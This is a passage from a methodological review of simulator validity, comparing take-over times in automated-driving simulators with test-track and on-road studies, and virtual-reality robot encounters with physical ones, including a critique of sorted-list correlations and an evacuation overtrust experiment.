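Take-over research mainly concerns cars that SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes as Level 3. These cars drive themselves under certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may stop watching the road but must resume control when the car signals. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, trace the usual way of studying take-overs to a 2013 experiment in which drivers doing a visually demanding task had 5 or 7 seconds to take control.

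*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a typical recent take-over experiment, run in a fixed-base simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drives itself along a straight road while the volunteer does something else. After 30 to 60 seconds, it issues a take-over request, seven seconds (the time budget) before it would run into a crash ahead. The volunteer takes control at once and then rates the experience. Each volunteer does this nine times.

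Take-over time is the time between the request and the driver's first deliberate action. Researchers commonly record this action once the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. Others record it when the driver presses a button to switch off the automation, and this difference makes results harder to compare. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

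### A simulator and a Tesla on the motorway

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) made the most direct comparison of take-over times in a simulator and on the road. Twenty-six people drove a fixed-base simulator built from a complete Jaguar cab, and twelve others drove a Tesla Model S along two English motorways using Autopilot. In both settings, a display and a recorded voice prompted the driver every 30 to 45 seconds either to resume control or to hand it back to the car. There was no emergency, and drivers could wait until they felt it was safe.

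The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. Handing control to the car took 4.20 seconds in the simulator and 3.18 on the road. Both differences were significant, and Eriksson and colleagues accepted that the simulator lacked absolute validity.

The two groups also differed in more than the setting. In the simulator, drivers could switch the automation off only by pressing a button on a touchscreen in the centre of the car. In the Tesla they could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk beside it, none of which requires looking away from the road. The road drivers had taken extended driver training, for insurance reasons, and had used driver-assistance systems before, while the simulator drivers had never used any. The researchers timed the road responses by hand from video of the instrument panel, whereas the simulator timing ran until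 the driver completed the action.

Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge the differences in controls and experience but attribute most of the gap to the setting, because two earlier comparisons of in-car tasks had found differences of similar size. Those comparisons show only that the setting could have produced the whole gap. Resuming control took 48% longer in the simulator than on the road, while in the Daimler experiment tasks on the in-car system took only 11% to 21% longer in the simulators. The touchscreen and the lack of experience may well account for some of the rest.

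### What sorting does to a correlation

Eriksson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the evidence for relative validity was strong, because simulator and road times correlated at 0.97 for resuming control and 0.96 for handing it over. To calculate these correlations, they matched each road driver with a simulator driver of the same sex and similar age and experience, and randomly discarded responses until both drivers in each pair had the same number. They then sorted the simulator times and the road times separately, from fastest to slowest, and correlated the two lists.

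Sorting the two lists destroys the pairing. Both lists can then only rise, so their correlation can't be negative and will nearly always be high. The table shows this with invented times, in seconds, for five pairs of drivers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, by pair | 5.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | |
| Road, by pair | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 | −0.03 |
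| Simulator, sorted | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | |
| Road, sorted | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.996 |

In these data, a simulator driver's time does not predict the matched road driver's time, but sorting the same ten numbers produces an almost perfect correlation. The reported p-values, below 0.0001, are uninformative because they test whether the correlation is zero, and two sorted lists of varied times could hardly be uncorrelated.

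Eriksson and colleagues also correlated the pairs' ratings of workload and of the automation, this time without sorting them. The nine correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.14, and none was significant. The researchers suggest that the ratings were too subjective and the sample too small. A simpler explanation is that the members of each pair were different people, alike only in sex, age and driving experience, so there was little reason to expect their ratings or response times to match.

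A correlation between sorted lists gives some information about the shapes of the two distributions. It is close to 1 if one distribution is roughly a stretched or shifted copy of the other. If every road time were half the corresponding simulator time, the correlation would be 1, even though the simulator would be wrong by a factor of two. The correlation can also be high even when the shapes are very different. Large sorted samples from a bell curve and from a flat distribution, in which all values in a range are equally common, would correlate at about 0.98.

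The study's figures show that correlation is a blunt measure of how well simulator times predict road times. For resuming control, the fastest, median and slowest road times were 61%, 68% and 60% of the simulator times, so multiplying simulator times by about two-thirds would give a fair estimate of the road times. For handing control over, the percentages were 47%, 76% and 105%, so no single multiplier would work. Yet the correlations of 0.97 and 0.96 barely distinguish the two cases. This is only a rough check, because the fastest and slowest times are single responses.

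To test relative validity, a study needs to compare conditions, and the only comparison here was between resuming control and giving it up. In the simulator, the median time for resuming control was 0.36 seconds longer than for giving it up, but on the road it was 0.10 seconds shorter. This mismatch doesn't support the simulator's validity, but it is weak evidence against it because the Tesla's controls required different movements for the two actions. A better test would use the same controls in both settings, give drivers a side task on only some trials, and compare how much the task slows them in each setting.

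### Real obstacles on a test track

The motorway drivers faced no hazard, so the comparison provides little evidence about urgent take-overs. Researchers can add a hazard on a test track. *The real T(h)OR* (2019) describes a set-up in which a driving robot operated a real car and people busy with another task had to take over and avoid a real obstacle.

The same team then ran a full experiment. In *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track*, Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues (2021) gave 22 people four critical take-over requests. They varied whether people read from a handheld device or did a listening task, and timed the requests for moments of higher or lower mental load. One aim was to test whether the main simulator findings held when people could feel the car move and could hit a real object.

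People who had been using a handheld device controlled the car significantly worse after taking over and got into more safety-critical situations. Wintersberger and colleagues concluded that looking at and thinking about another task mainly harms take-overs, and that holding something matters less.

Reaction times were significantly shorter than in simulator studies, and the type of side task barely affected them, although meta-analyses of mostly simulator studies find that handheld devices slow people down. With 22 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the side task. The simulator studies were also run by other teams with different simulators, participants and tasks, so the faster reactions could come from the danger, the motion or something else. Wintersberger and colleagues recommend that researchers pay more attention to how people drive after taking over,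 and less to reaction times alone.

In another track experiment, the side task did change the take-over time. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, recruited members of the public for a Wizard of Oz study of a traffic-jam system. Participants played Tetris, watched a documentary, and read and summarised a text, for about 15 minutes each. They took longer to resume control after the documentary or the text than after Tetris. This agrees with the researchers' earlier meta-analysis, which suggested that a task's effect depends on how much it resembles driving. This agreement is better evidence of relative validity than the sorted correlations, because it concerns the effect of changing a condition.

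Liang and colleagues compare the simulator average of 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 take-overs that car makers reported from their own test vehicles. They see this as a sign that real-car times can differ substantially from simulator times. But test drivers are trained and are supposed to be watching the road, so much of the difference could come from who was driving.

### Do the after-effects of automation appear on a track?

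Simulator studies have also found that people drive worse for a while after taking over than when they have been driving all along. They start steering round an obstacle later and then swerve harder. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, looked for these effects on a Swedish test track. Seventeen employees of Volvo Cars followed a robot-controlled car at up to about 70 km/h. A hidden driver in the back seat stood in for the automation while participants played a game on a tablet.

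The obstacle was a set of traffic cones laid out like roadworks. Each person met it four times: once for practice, once while driving manually, once after 4.5 minutes of automation, and once after 14 minutes of automation. The table shows averages for the last three encounters.

| | Manual | After 4.5 minutes of automation | After 14 minutes of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first cone when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
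| Highest speed | 65 km/h | 68 km/h | 68 km/h |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

After automation, people started to steer a little earlier than in manual driving, not later, and nobody crashed. Their manoeuvres were only mildly harsher, with peak accelerations 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as in manual driving, compared with 1.7 times in one simulator study and two to three times in another. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers slowed slightly while they found the pedals and then sped up to catch the car ahead, which made the turns sharper.

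They think simulators probably exaggerate the after-effects, but the track experiment cannot establish this, as they partly acknowledge. In the simulator studies, the request to take over came when the obstacle appeared. On the track it came five to seven seconds earlier, so most people had their hands on the wheel before they could see the cones. Speeds were also lower on the track, and everyone had practised. The manual run always came before the automated ones, so people may have steered earlier after automation just because they had learned the layout.

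A longer period of automation lengthened the average take-over time from 2.91 to 3.53 seconds, mostly because of a problem with the controls. To switch the automation off, people had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds. After the longer drive, four of the 17 let go too soon and had to try again. Without those four, the average was 3.12 seconds. A simulator study with different buttons would have had a different result, and researchers could easily mistake that for a difference in behaviour.

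Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) used a more dangerous event in *It's about time!* After 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lane and revealed a stationary balloon car about three seconds away. Fifteen people had been driving with adaptive cruise control, which holds the speed and the distance to the car in front. Another 33 had been using simulated automation and received a take-over request either 9 or 18 seconds before the balloon car. All 48 avoided it. Those given the 18-second request swerved most gently, and those given the 9-second request swerved only slightly harder than the cruise-control group.

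The experiment did not reproduce the severe after-effects seen in simulators or a simulator finding about time budgets. A review that Pipkorn and colleagues cite estimated that each extra second of budget lengthens the take-over time by 0.27 seconds, so nine more seconds should have added 2.4 seconds. On the track they added about 0.6 seconds (95% interval −0.6 to 1.8). But the review's estimate came largely from urgent requests and may not apply when drivers have 18 seconds.

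The balloon car was visible over a crest about 11 seconds before the drivers reached it, so the event was less of a surprise than it sounds. All 15 people in the cruise-control group said they had noticed it before the car ahead moved away. In an earlier experiment with the same event, people supervised a nearly perfect assistance system that gave no warning, and about a third of them crashed. Whether and when the driver gets a warning may therefore matter more than whether the experiment takes place in a simulator or on a track. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run the same protocol in a simulator and on a track, as Pipkorn and colleagues propose.

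### Hidden drivers in real traffic

A test track has no other traffic, and participants know that something is going to happen. For *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023) had 20 people drive a Wizard of Oz car through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. The simulated system became available whenever conditions were suitable, and drivers could do other things while it was active.

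Drivers needed less time to resume control as they gained experience, as they do in simulators. The after-effects on their driving were close to negligible, as on the Swedish track. The study supports simulator findings about practice, but it cannot confirm or refute those about urgent requests because nobody had to respond to an emergency. An earlier on-road study by Naujoks and colleagues, which Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues describe, also found that drivers resumed control safely and were driving steadily again within five seconds.

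Attention may recover more slowly than steering. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites on-road research which found that drivers need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road as much as in normal manual driving. An experiment that measures only take-over time would not detect this delay, whether it is run in a simulator, on a test track or on a motorway.

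The Wizard of Oz method simulates the automation instead of the road. A person cannot position a car as precisely and repeatably as a computer can. *Do you trust me?* reduced this problem by using the car's cruise control to handle the speed and having the same experimenter steer for every participant. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a hazard that suddenly came into view. The researchers took this as a sign of trust in the system, but people might sit still for other reasons, such as surprise or the presence of an experimenter in the back seat.

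### The objection to the experiment itself

All of these studies test whether simulator results hold up in a real car. De Winter and colleagues argue that the take-over experiments themselves bear little resemblance to real automated driving. They draw on Zhang's meta-analysis of 129 studies and their own check of the same studies, 96% of which used simulators. The median driving time, including practice, was 36 minutes in the 91 experiments for which they had a figure. For 93% of the reported take-over times, the driver had received a request to take over.

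They make several points about realism:

- In American test vehicles, people usually take over without any request. Of almost 160,000 recorded take-overs, the human driver initiated three-quarters.
- At 120 km/h, a seven-second warning requires the car to detect the obstacle from 233 metres away. A car that could do this reliably ought to be able to brake or steer round the obstacle itself.
- Drives of under an hour, often with several take-overs, leave people little time to get drowsy, so the average times of 1 to 4 seconds may be too optimistic.
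- Some people respond much more slowly than average, so a share of drivers would still crash with a seven-second budget.

De Winter and colleagues argue that researchers keep giving drivers 5 to 7 seconds to take over because it is convenient. This budget produces an exciting but manageable manoeuvre and tidy data. With less time, some participants crash and their data become unusable, while with more, response times vary so widely that differences between conditions are hard to detect. They also argue that decades of research on braking had already shown much of what the experiments found, such as slower responses in complex situations.

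De Winter and colleagues published objections from reviewers and colleagues alongside their own replies. One objection is that take-over requests will become more common as technology improves. They reply that drivers can't rely on requests unless the car always issues them when needed, and that a car this reliable might as well drive itself all the time. This reply overlooks the possibility that a car may detect that it is approaching a tunnel, or that heavy rain has started, without being able to drive safely in either. De Winter and colleagues accept elsewhere that maps can predict roadworks and motorway exits. But in such cases the car could give 20 seconds' notice or more, so they don't justify a seven-second budget.

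They answer the objection that it is useful to know how long a time budget has to be by noting that only a handful of studies tried budgets above 15 seconds. Others object that more take-over studies are needed because there is too little research on fatigue. They reply that tired drivers could take over quickly even in the studies lasting up to three hours. They suggest that naturalistic data might be needed instead, because drivers in such studies learn to expect the requests and get faster, which hides the effect of fatigue.

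In the exchange most important for validation, critics said that findings about braking in ordinary cars cannot be carried over to automated ones, because results always depend on context. De Winter and colleagues replied that, if so, researchers should use real automated cars instead of simulators. The critics could answer that the problem is a matter of degree, since a simulator can at least reproduce the change from automated to manual driving. But they would have to show that the simulator reproduces it well enough, which requires the comparisons that most of the 129 studies lack.

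Wintersberger's and Eriksson's teams found faster responses in real cars than in simulators, which makes simulator times look cautious. But the drivers in the real cars were also taking part in an experiment with repeated requests. An owner who has used the system for months without a problem, and gets a request after two hours of watching films, may be slower than anyone in either setting. So although simulator times were longer than test-car times, test-car times may be shorter than those in daily use. None of these experiments measures response times in daily use, so a manufacturer should not assume that simulator times leave a margin of safety.

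### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the standard experiment despite the criticism, even at Delft, where de Winter and Eisma work. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), another Delft simulator study, the simulated car drove at 100 km/h and issued its takeover request seven seconds before a crash scene, 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study from December 2025, gave drivers a text to read and eight seconds to take over.

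Two simulator studies have changed parts of the design. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, tested 32 people with varied side tasks and different amounts of switching between them, instead of setting everyone a single task. Both changes significantly affected how well people took over. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), the seat reclined to 45 degrees and some participants were allowed to sleep. They then had 30 seconds to take over before the car stopped by itself.

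The choice of hazard may matter more than the side task. In a simulator experiment reported in *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), people's manoeuvres were longer and more variable when the hazard was a pedestrian than when it was a crash scene. Side tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car. This result cannot be checked against the track experiments with cones and balloon cars, because their obstacles did not move.

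Other researchers want the car to adapt its request to the driver and the situation. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) suggests longer time budgets for take-overs that involve no hazard. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed time budget can suit all drivers and situations, and propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. If the prediction is right, this would give enough time to the slow responders that de Winter and colleagues worry about. But a model trained on simulator data would reproduce any difference between take-over times in the simulator and in real driving, so the proposal makes validation more important.

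Real cars can give drivers far less warning than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study, reports driving tests of two cars in situations that their steering systems could not handle. On average, the warning came 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did, which is too late for any driver who relied on it to respond.

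A few teams are studying failures that come without warning. DEKRA's *great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, the German vehicle-testing company's account of its own track study, describes a "silent error". After several uneventful laps and either a false alarm or a justified request to take over, the car began to drift without warning. A safety driver in the passenger seat secretly controlled the car with a joystick.

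Bazilinskyy, de Winter and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a Wizard of Oz car in real Dutch traffic jams. The assessors sat behind the real driver, at a dummy steering wheel, and watched live video of the road ahead. They received 88 take-over requests, and took control another 43 times without being asked, often to keep up with traffic. Most never stopped monitoring the road. Their behaviour was closer to that recorded in test drivers than to the standard experiment, in which people wait for a request. But one assessor said he stayed alert because of his job, and ordinary drivers would probably relax more.

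Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that most of the evidence on take-overs still comes from simulators, although on-road research is growing. They note that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems because of low demand, high costs and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. Until more people own such cars, researchers will have few ordinary users to observe, and the effect of months of uneventful automated driving on take-over times will remain unmeasured.

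## Robots met in virtual reality and in the same room

Indoor robots are easier than cars to compare with their virtual copies because they move slowly, fit in a laboratory and can share a room with a volunteer at little risk. Robotics researchers have compared real and virtual robots on how close people let them come, how people walk past them and work beside them, and whether people trust them enough to follow them. Trust is the hardest to test, because it matters most in emergencies.

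### How close people stand

Designers need to know how close a robot can come before people feel uneasy, and researchers often treat distance as a sign of trust. Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World*, found that people preferred to be closer to a physical robot than to a virtual one, and that the virtual robot made them more uncomfortable. Li's 2018 thesis of the same title describes the robot as Pepper, a humanoid on wheels.

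Li and colleagues also varied how familiar the virtual scene looked. The distances were consistent across these scenes, which they took as a sign that researchers can study robots in many different virtual settings. This is reasonable for comparing virtual scenes with each other, but the scenes can agree because they share the same error, as two driving simulators running the same software can.

*Toward Virtual Reality-based Evaluation of Robot Navigation among People*, by Grzeskowiak, Babel and colleagues (2020), reports a difference in the opposite direction. A real Pepper rolled slowly back and forth, and people tried to stay 1.5 metres in front of it. They averaged 1.39 metres when they shared a room with the robot. They averaged 1.03 metres in VR, where they saw an avatar of the robot while the real one moved elsewhere. The team suggests that people feared a collision less in VR.

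Only five people provided usable data, so even if all five had come closer in VR, a sign test would not have reached significance. The team recorded positions with cameras in the real condition, but with a body suit and the robot's own wheel sensors in VR. The wheel sensors overestimated the robot's speed, so the virtual robot moved faster than the real one. Some of the 36-centimetre difference may therefore be measurement error. Some participants could also hear the real robot moving and used the sound to time their steps.

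The tasks also differed. Li and colleagues measured the distance people preferred, while Grzeskowiak and colleagues measured how well people kept a distance someone else had chosen. Kamide and colleagues (2014) found no difference between the personal space people wanted from a real humanoid and from a virtual one. Headsets tend to make objects look closer than they are, which would lead people to stand further back, but only Li and colleagues' result fits this explanation. These studies do not support a general correction for distances measured in VR.

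### A museum tour in three settings

In *Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023), a wheeled robot with a touchscreen led people round five paintings in a small gallery and told them about each one. Ten people took the tour in a real room, ten in a headset, and ten on a computer screen with a gamepad. The team measured trust and engagement with questionnaires, and recorded how long people listened and how far they stood from the robot. They concluded that neither trust nor engagement depended on the setting.

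The study was too small to support this conclusion. The team calculated that it had a 27% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one it observed on the engagement questionnaire, and a 15.5% chance on the trust questionnaire. On a scale of 0 to 100, trust averaged 83.9 in the real gallery and 78.8 in VR. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 points lower in VR to 5 points higher. The answers to the trust questions were also too inconsistent with one another for the team to rely on them.

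Engagement scores were almost identical in the real gallery and in VR, at 5.20 and 5.21 out of 7. But the 95% interval extends about 0.9 points on either side, which is more than the 0.64-point gap between the real gallery and the screen, where the average was 4.56.

Plomin and colleagues knew that a non-significant result is weak evidence of agreement, so when they compared the real gallery with VR, they raised the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 to make agreement harder to claim. No difference reached even this threshold, and they argued that the two settings must therefore be very similar.

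The real gallery and VR differed on one measure. As people followed the robot to the first painting, they stayed 0.74 metres behind it in the real gallery and 0.98 metres behind it in VR. The p-value was 0.057, and the team counted any value below 0.20 as a difference. That p-value was adjusted for comparing three settings. A plain comparison of the two groups gives about 0.02.

Once people had stopped in front of a painting, their distances from the robot in the real gallery and in VR differed much less, by 1 to 11 centimetres on average. Plomin and colleagues infer that differences between the settings fade as people get used to the technology. Another explanation is that the robot had little influence on where people stood. As the team points out, each painting may have had a natural viewing spot. People in both galleries also had to come within reach of the robot's touchscreen to use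 it. They could choose their distance more freely on the walk to the first painting, which is where the settings differed.

Behaviour differed most in the screen setting, where people used a gamepad. At first they stayed about 2 metres behind the robot, partly because some were unsure how to steer and partly because two wanted to see both the robot and the painting. By the fifth painting, they stood about as close as everyone else. The questionnaires showed no significant difference between the screen and the other settings, although the difference in behaviour was obvious in the movement data.

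### Walking with a robot

In a more recent study, *Validating Virtual Reality for Studying Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction* (Arunachalam, Singamaneni and Alami, 2026), the same 21 people met a PR2, a wheeled robot with arms, in a room with motion-tracking cameras and in a virtual replica of that room. In one scenario their path crossed the robot's at a right angle, and in the other they passed it. Participants rated how comfortable the encounter was and how socially aware the robot seemed, and the team recorded their paths and head direction.

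The ratings were similar in the two settings, and Arunachalam and colleagues describe the way people moved as consistent between them. This is the most encouraging of the robot comparisons because it covers both what people did and what they thought. With 21 people tested twice, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the individual changes. If individual changes in the distance at which people pass the robot have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the study could miss an average shift of less than about 13 centimetres. A shift that small is unimportant in a wide hall but could matter in a hospital corridor where a robot has to squeeze past people.

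These encounters were also ordinary, so a developer would still not know whether a robot that passes too close or too fast makes people swerve by the same amount in VR as in the room.

In a larger experiment, Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) found that ratings did depend on the setting (*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*). Forty people followed a wheeled robot round a laboratory and then worked with it to inspect four pieces of art. Another 40 did the same in a browser-based copy of the laboratory, moving an avatar with the keyboard. Two further groups of 40 watched videos of the real or simulated encounters.

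People who followed the robot in simulation rated its ability to understand people's feelings and thoughts at 2.60 out of 5, compared with 2.11 from those who followed the real one. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations. A study with ten people in each setting, like the museum experiment, would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time. People also found the simulated tasks much more effortful, rating the effort at 3.53 out of 7, compared with 1.98 in the real laboratory. Ratings of discomfort did not differ significantly.

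The simulation may not have caused all of this. Tsoi and colleagues recruited people for the real laboratory through flyers and word of mouth, and everyone else through an online platform, so the groups may have had different attitudes towards robots. The team compared only ratings, not how people moved. Steering an avatar with a keyboard differs from walking in a headset, so the results apply more to browser simulations than to VR.

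### Working beside a robot arm

In factories, engineers want to know whether a moving robot distracts or stresses the person next to it. In *A comparison of the psychological effects of robot motion*, Sanders, Xie and Chen (2023) had 29 people stand at a desk and search for a target letter among 20 symbols on a monitor. Across the desk, a robot arm either stayed still or repeatedly reached towards them. Everyone did the task in the real room and in two virtual copies of it, one with simple graphics and one made from a laser scan, using the same desk and keys each time.

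The moving arm slowed people's responses by about 0.05 seconds on average. Sanders and colleagues found no significant difference in this effect between the real room and VR, and concluded that it was consistent. But their standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.08 seconds either way on the difference between the real and virtual effects, which is larger than the effect itself. The virtual robot could have had no effect on response times, or twice the real robot's effect, without the experiment detecting the difference.

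People were faster in VR whether or not the arm moved, by 0.05 seconds in the scanned room and 0.08 seconds in the simple one. Several participants thought the virtual rooms had fewer distractions or felt like a game. A factory that used these times to set a work rate would expect people to work about 5% to 7% faster than they really do.

The mental workload questionnaire gave a clearer result. In the real room, the moving arm raised scores by 7.6 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was 75% smaller in the scanned room and 95% smaller in the simple one, and both reductions were significant. An engineer who compared a moving and a still robot only in VR would conclude that the movement adds almost nothing to mental workload.

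Sanders and colleagues suggest that VR was fun enough to hide the extra load, so the questionnaire did not detect it even though the robot still distracted people. Alternatively, the virtual robot may really have been less of a burden. Four people said it did not bother them because they knew it was virtual, but another four said the real robot did not worry them because they knew it would not hurt them.

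The anxiety results are harder to interpret. People felt significantly more tense when the real arm moved, but not when the virtual ones did. The interaction between movement and setting was not significant (p = 0.163), so the experiment does not show whether the effects differ. The real arm stayed still whenever people wore the headset, but at least two of them thought it was moving, which may have reduced the difference between the settings.

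### Whether ratings can stand in for behaviour

Researchers could check a simulator with questionnaires, which are cheaper than measuring behaviour, if the two measures always showed the same gap between meeting a robot in virtual reality and meeting it in person. The table compares the four studies above that measured both.

| Study | What people did in VR | What people reported in VR |
|---|---|---|
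| Li and colleagues | Preferred to be farther from the robot | More discomfort |
| Plomin and colleagues | Followed the robot from farther away at first | No significant difference in trust or engagement |
| Arunachalam and colleagues | Moved in similar ways | Similar comfort and similar views of the robot |
| Sanders and colleagues | Responded faster, with a similar slowing when the robot moved | Much less extra workload when the robot moved |

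Ratings and behaviour agree in the first and third studies, but not in the other two. Earlier work was no more consistent. According to Sanders and colleagues, Kamide's participants wanted the same personal space from the real and virtual robots but did not find them equally "under control". In an experiment by Weistroffer and colleagues (2014), people preferred to be farther from an industrial robot in both reality and VR, but they showed more physiological stress at close range only in reality.

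A questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. One reason may be that people judge each setting by its own standards. Someone who rates a virtual task as easy may mean it was easy compared with other games.

The VR replication in which people were more likely to keep a secret for a non-social robot is weaker evidence of a gap between VR and real-world behaviour than it first appears. It is probably the experiment by Wijnen and colleagues (2020), which Plomin and colleagues describe. Wijnen's team compared their VR results with an earlier study by other researchers instead of running their own real-world condition. They acknowledged that they had probably not reproduced that study closely enough, which could explain the different result.

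### Following a robot that has already failed

A robot can guide people out of a burning building only if they follow it, but following it is dangerous when it is wrong. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied this problem online and in a real building.

For the online experiments in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) built a web game in which people had to find the exit of an office-like maze. They recruited 106 people for one experiment and 129 for the other through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To create time pressure, they offered a bonus for getting out quickly or told people they had to leave within a time limit to survive.

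Before each of two rounds, people chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or led people to a corner with no exit and stopped. After poor guidance, self-reported trust fell by 53%. People who said they trusted the robot were much more likely to have chosen it, with a correlation of 0.745 between the two yes-or-no answers. This correlation may be too high, because people reported their trust after making the choice and may have wanted to sound consistent.

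The result was very different in the real building. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), the same three researchers and two colleagues had a robot guide 26 volunteers to a conference room, and it guided half of them badly. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) describes what happened next. While the volunteers were behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, and the smoke set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

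All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it guide badly. The sample is small, but if people in the building followed a failed robot only half the time, the chance of all 13 following it would be about 1 in 8,000. Those 13 results are compatible with a true rate as low as about 80%, which would still be very high for a robot that had just made a mistake.

Robinette had expected people to ignore a robot that had already proved unreliable. Robinette's employer, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, suggests that volunteers may have seen the robot as an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. They began to doubt it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

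The contrast suggests that online simulations can seriously understate how willing people are to follow a faulty robot, which could lead designers to solve the wrong problem. Designers who relied on the maze results would worry that one mistake makes people abandon a helpful robot, and would look for ways to win back trust. In the building, the greater danger was that people trusted the robot too much.

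But the experiments were not matched, and the setting is only one of several differences between them:

- In the maze, people decided calmly before each round whether to use the robot. In the building, they decided in front of the smoke, with the robot already pointing the way.
- The maze robot failed at the task that people would need it for again, finding the exit. The real robot failed at an ordinary errand, and people may have thought that it would do better in an emergency.
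- The maze game included only failures that people were sure to notice. In pilot tests, some people followed a robot that was searching everywhere except the exit for more than 15 minutes before realising that it had failed. The team dropped this kind of failure because it made the experiment too long.

The last difference suggests that people may also trust robots too much in simulations if the robot's failure is not obvious. If so, the maze result is about how people react to a failure they have recognised, and some volunteers in the building may not have recognised the earlier bad guidance as a failure. This cannot explain everything, because an experimenter told several of these volunteers that the robot had broken down.

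Physical presence probably accounts for some of the contrast. Tsoi and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to carry out an unusual request from a robot in the same room than from one on live video. Those experiments involved no danger. To separate the effects of presence and danger, researchers could run the building experiment in a headset, with the same earlier failure, smoke and choice of exits.

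The emergency in the building was not real either. Robinette and colleagues describe the basic difficulty of studying trust as making people believe they are at risk while keeping them safe. Volunteers in a university experiment may have followed the robot partly because they assumed the researchers would not let it lead them into danger. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) define trust in terms of the risk a person accepts by relying on a robot, and acknowledge that some of their own experiments conflict with this account.

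### How often anyone checks

Matched comparisons are a small part of the research on virtual robots. Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler (2026), in *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses*, searched for studies since 2015 that used extended reality to investigate social robots. Extended reality includes VR and systems that add virtual objects to a view of the real world. Of 6,527 search results, 33 met their criteria, which excluded industrial robots and screen-based simulations.

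Twenty of the studies used VR. The most common devices were Microsoft's HoloLens (eight studies), which overlays virtual objects on the real room, and HTC's Vive headsets (seven). Twelve studies did not report which device they used, so readers cannot tell whether a result came from the robot or from a headset with a narrow view. Pepper appeared in eight studies and the smaller humanoid NAO in six. In 15 studies, participants did not interact with the robot at all. Those results concern what people think of a robot they are watching, and may not apply when it speaks to them or gets in their way.

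The 33 studies had about 1,080 participants, or roughly 33 each, and more than half of the participants were university students. If a study of that size splits people into two groups, it can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Questionnaires were the most common source of data, used in 29 studies, while only seven studies took physiological measurements. Ratings and behaviour often disagree, so a field that relies this heavily on questionnaires could easily miss differences between how people behave with a robot in virtual reality and in the same room.

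In the review by Helgert and colleagues, eight studies named checking simulated results against reality as future work, and eight listed doubts about realism among their limitations. The review does not count how many studies compared their virtual robot with a physical one, yet it introduces VR as a valid research tool on the grounds that people in virtual environments often behave as they do in physical ones. Sanders and colleagues looked specifically for comparisons between physical and virtual robots and found few, with mixed results.

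## Simulator behaviour checked against observed traffic

In most of the comparisons so far, the people in the real setting were volunteers who knew that researchers were watching. Researchers can instead film ordinary traffic at places similar to the simulated one and compare it with what volunteers did in the simulator. The Spanish team that compared simulator drivers with laser readings of passing cars also observed ordinary traffic, but measured only speed. It is harder to compare how a driver and a pedestrian settle who goes first.

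### What researchers gain and lose by filming strangers

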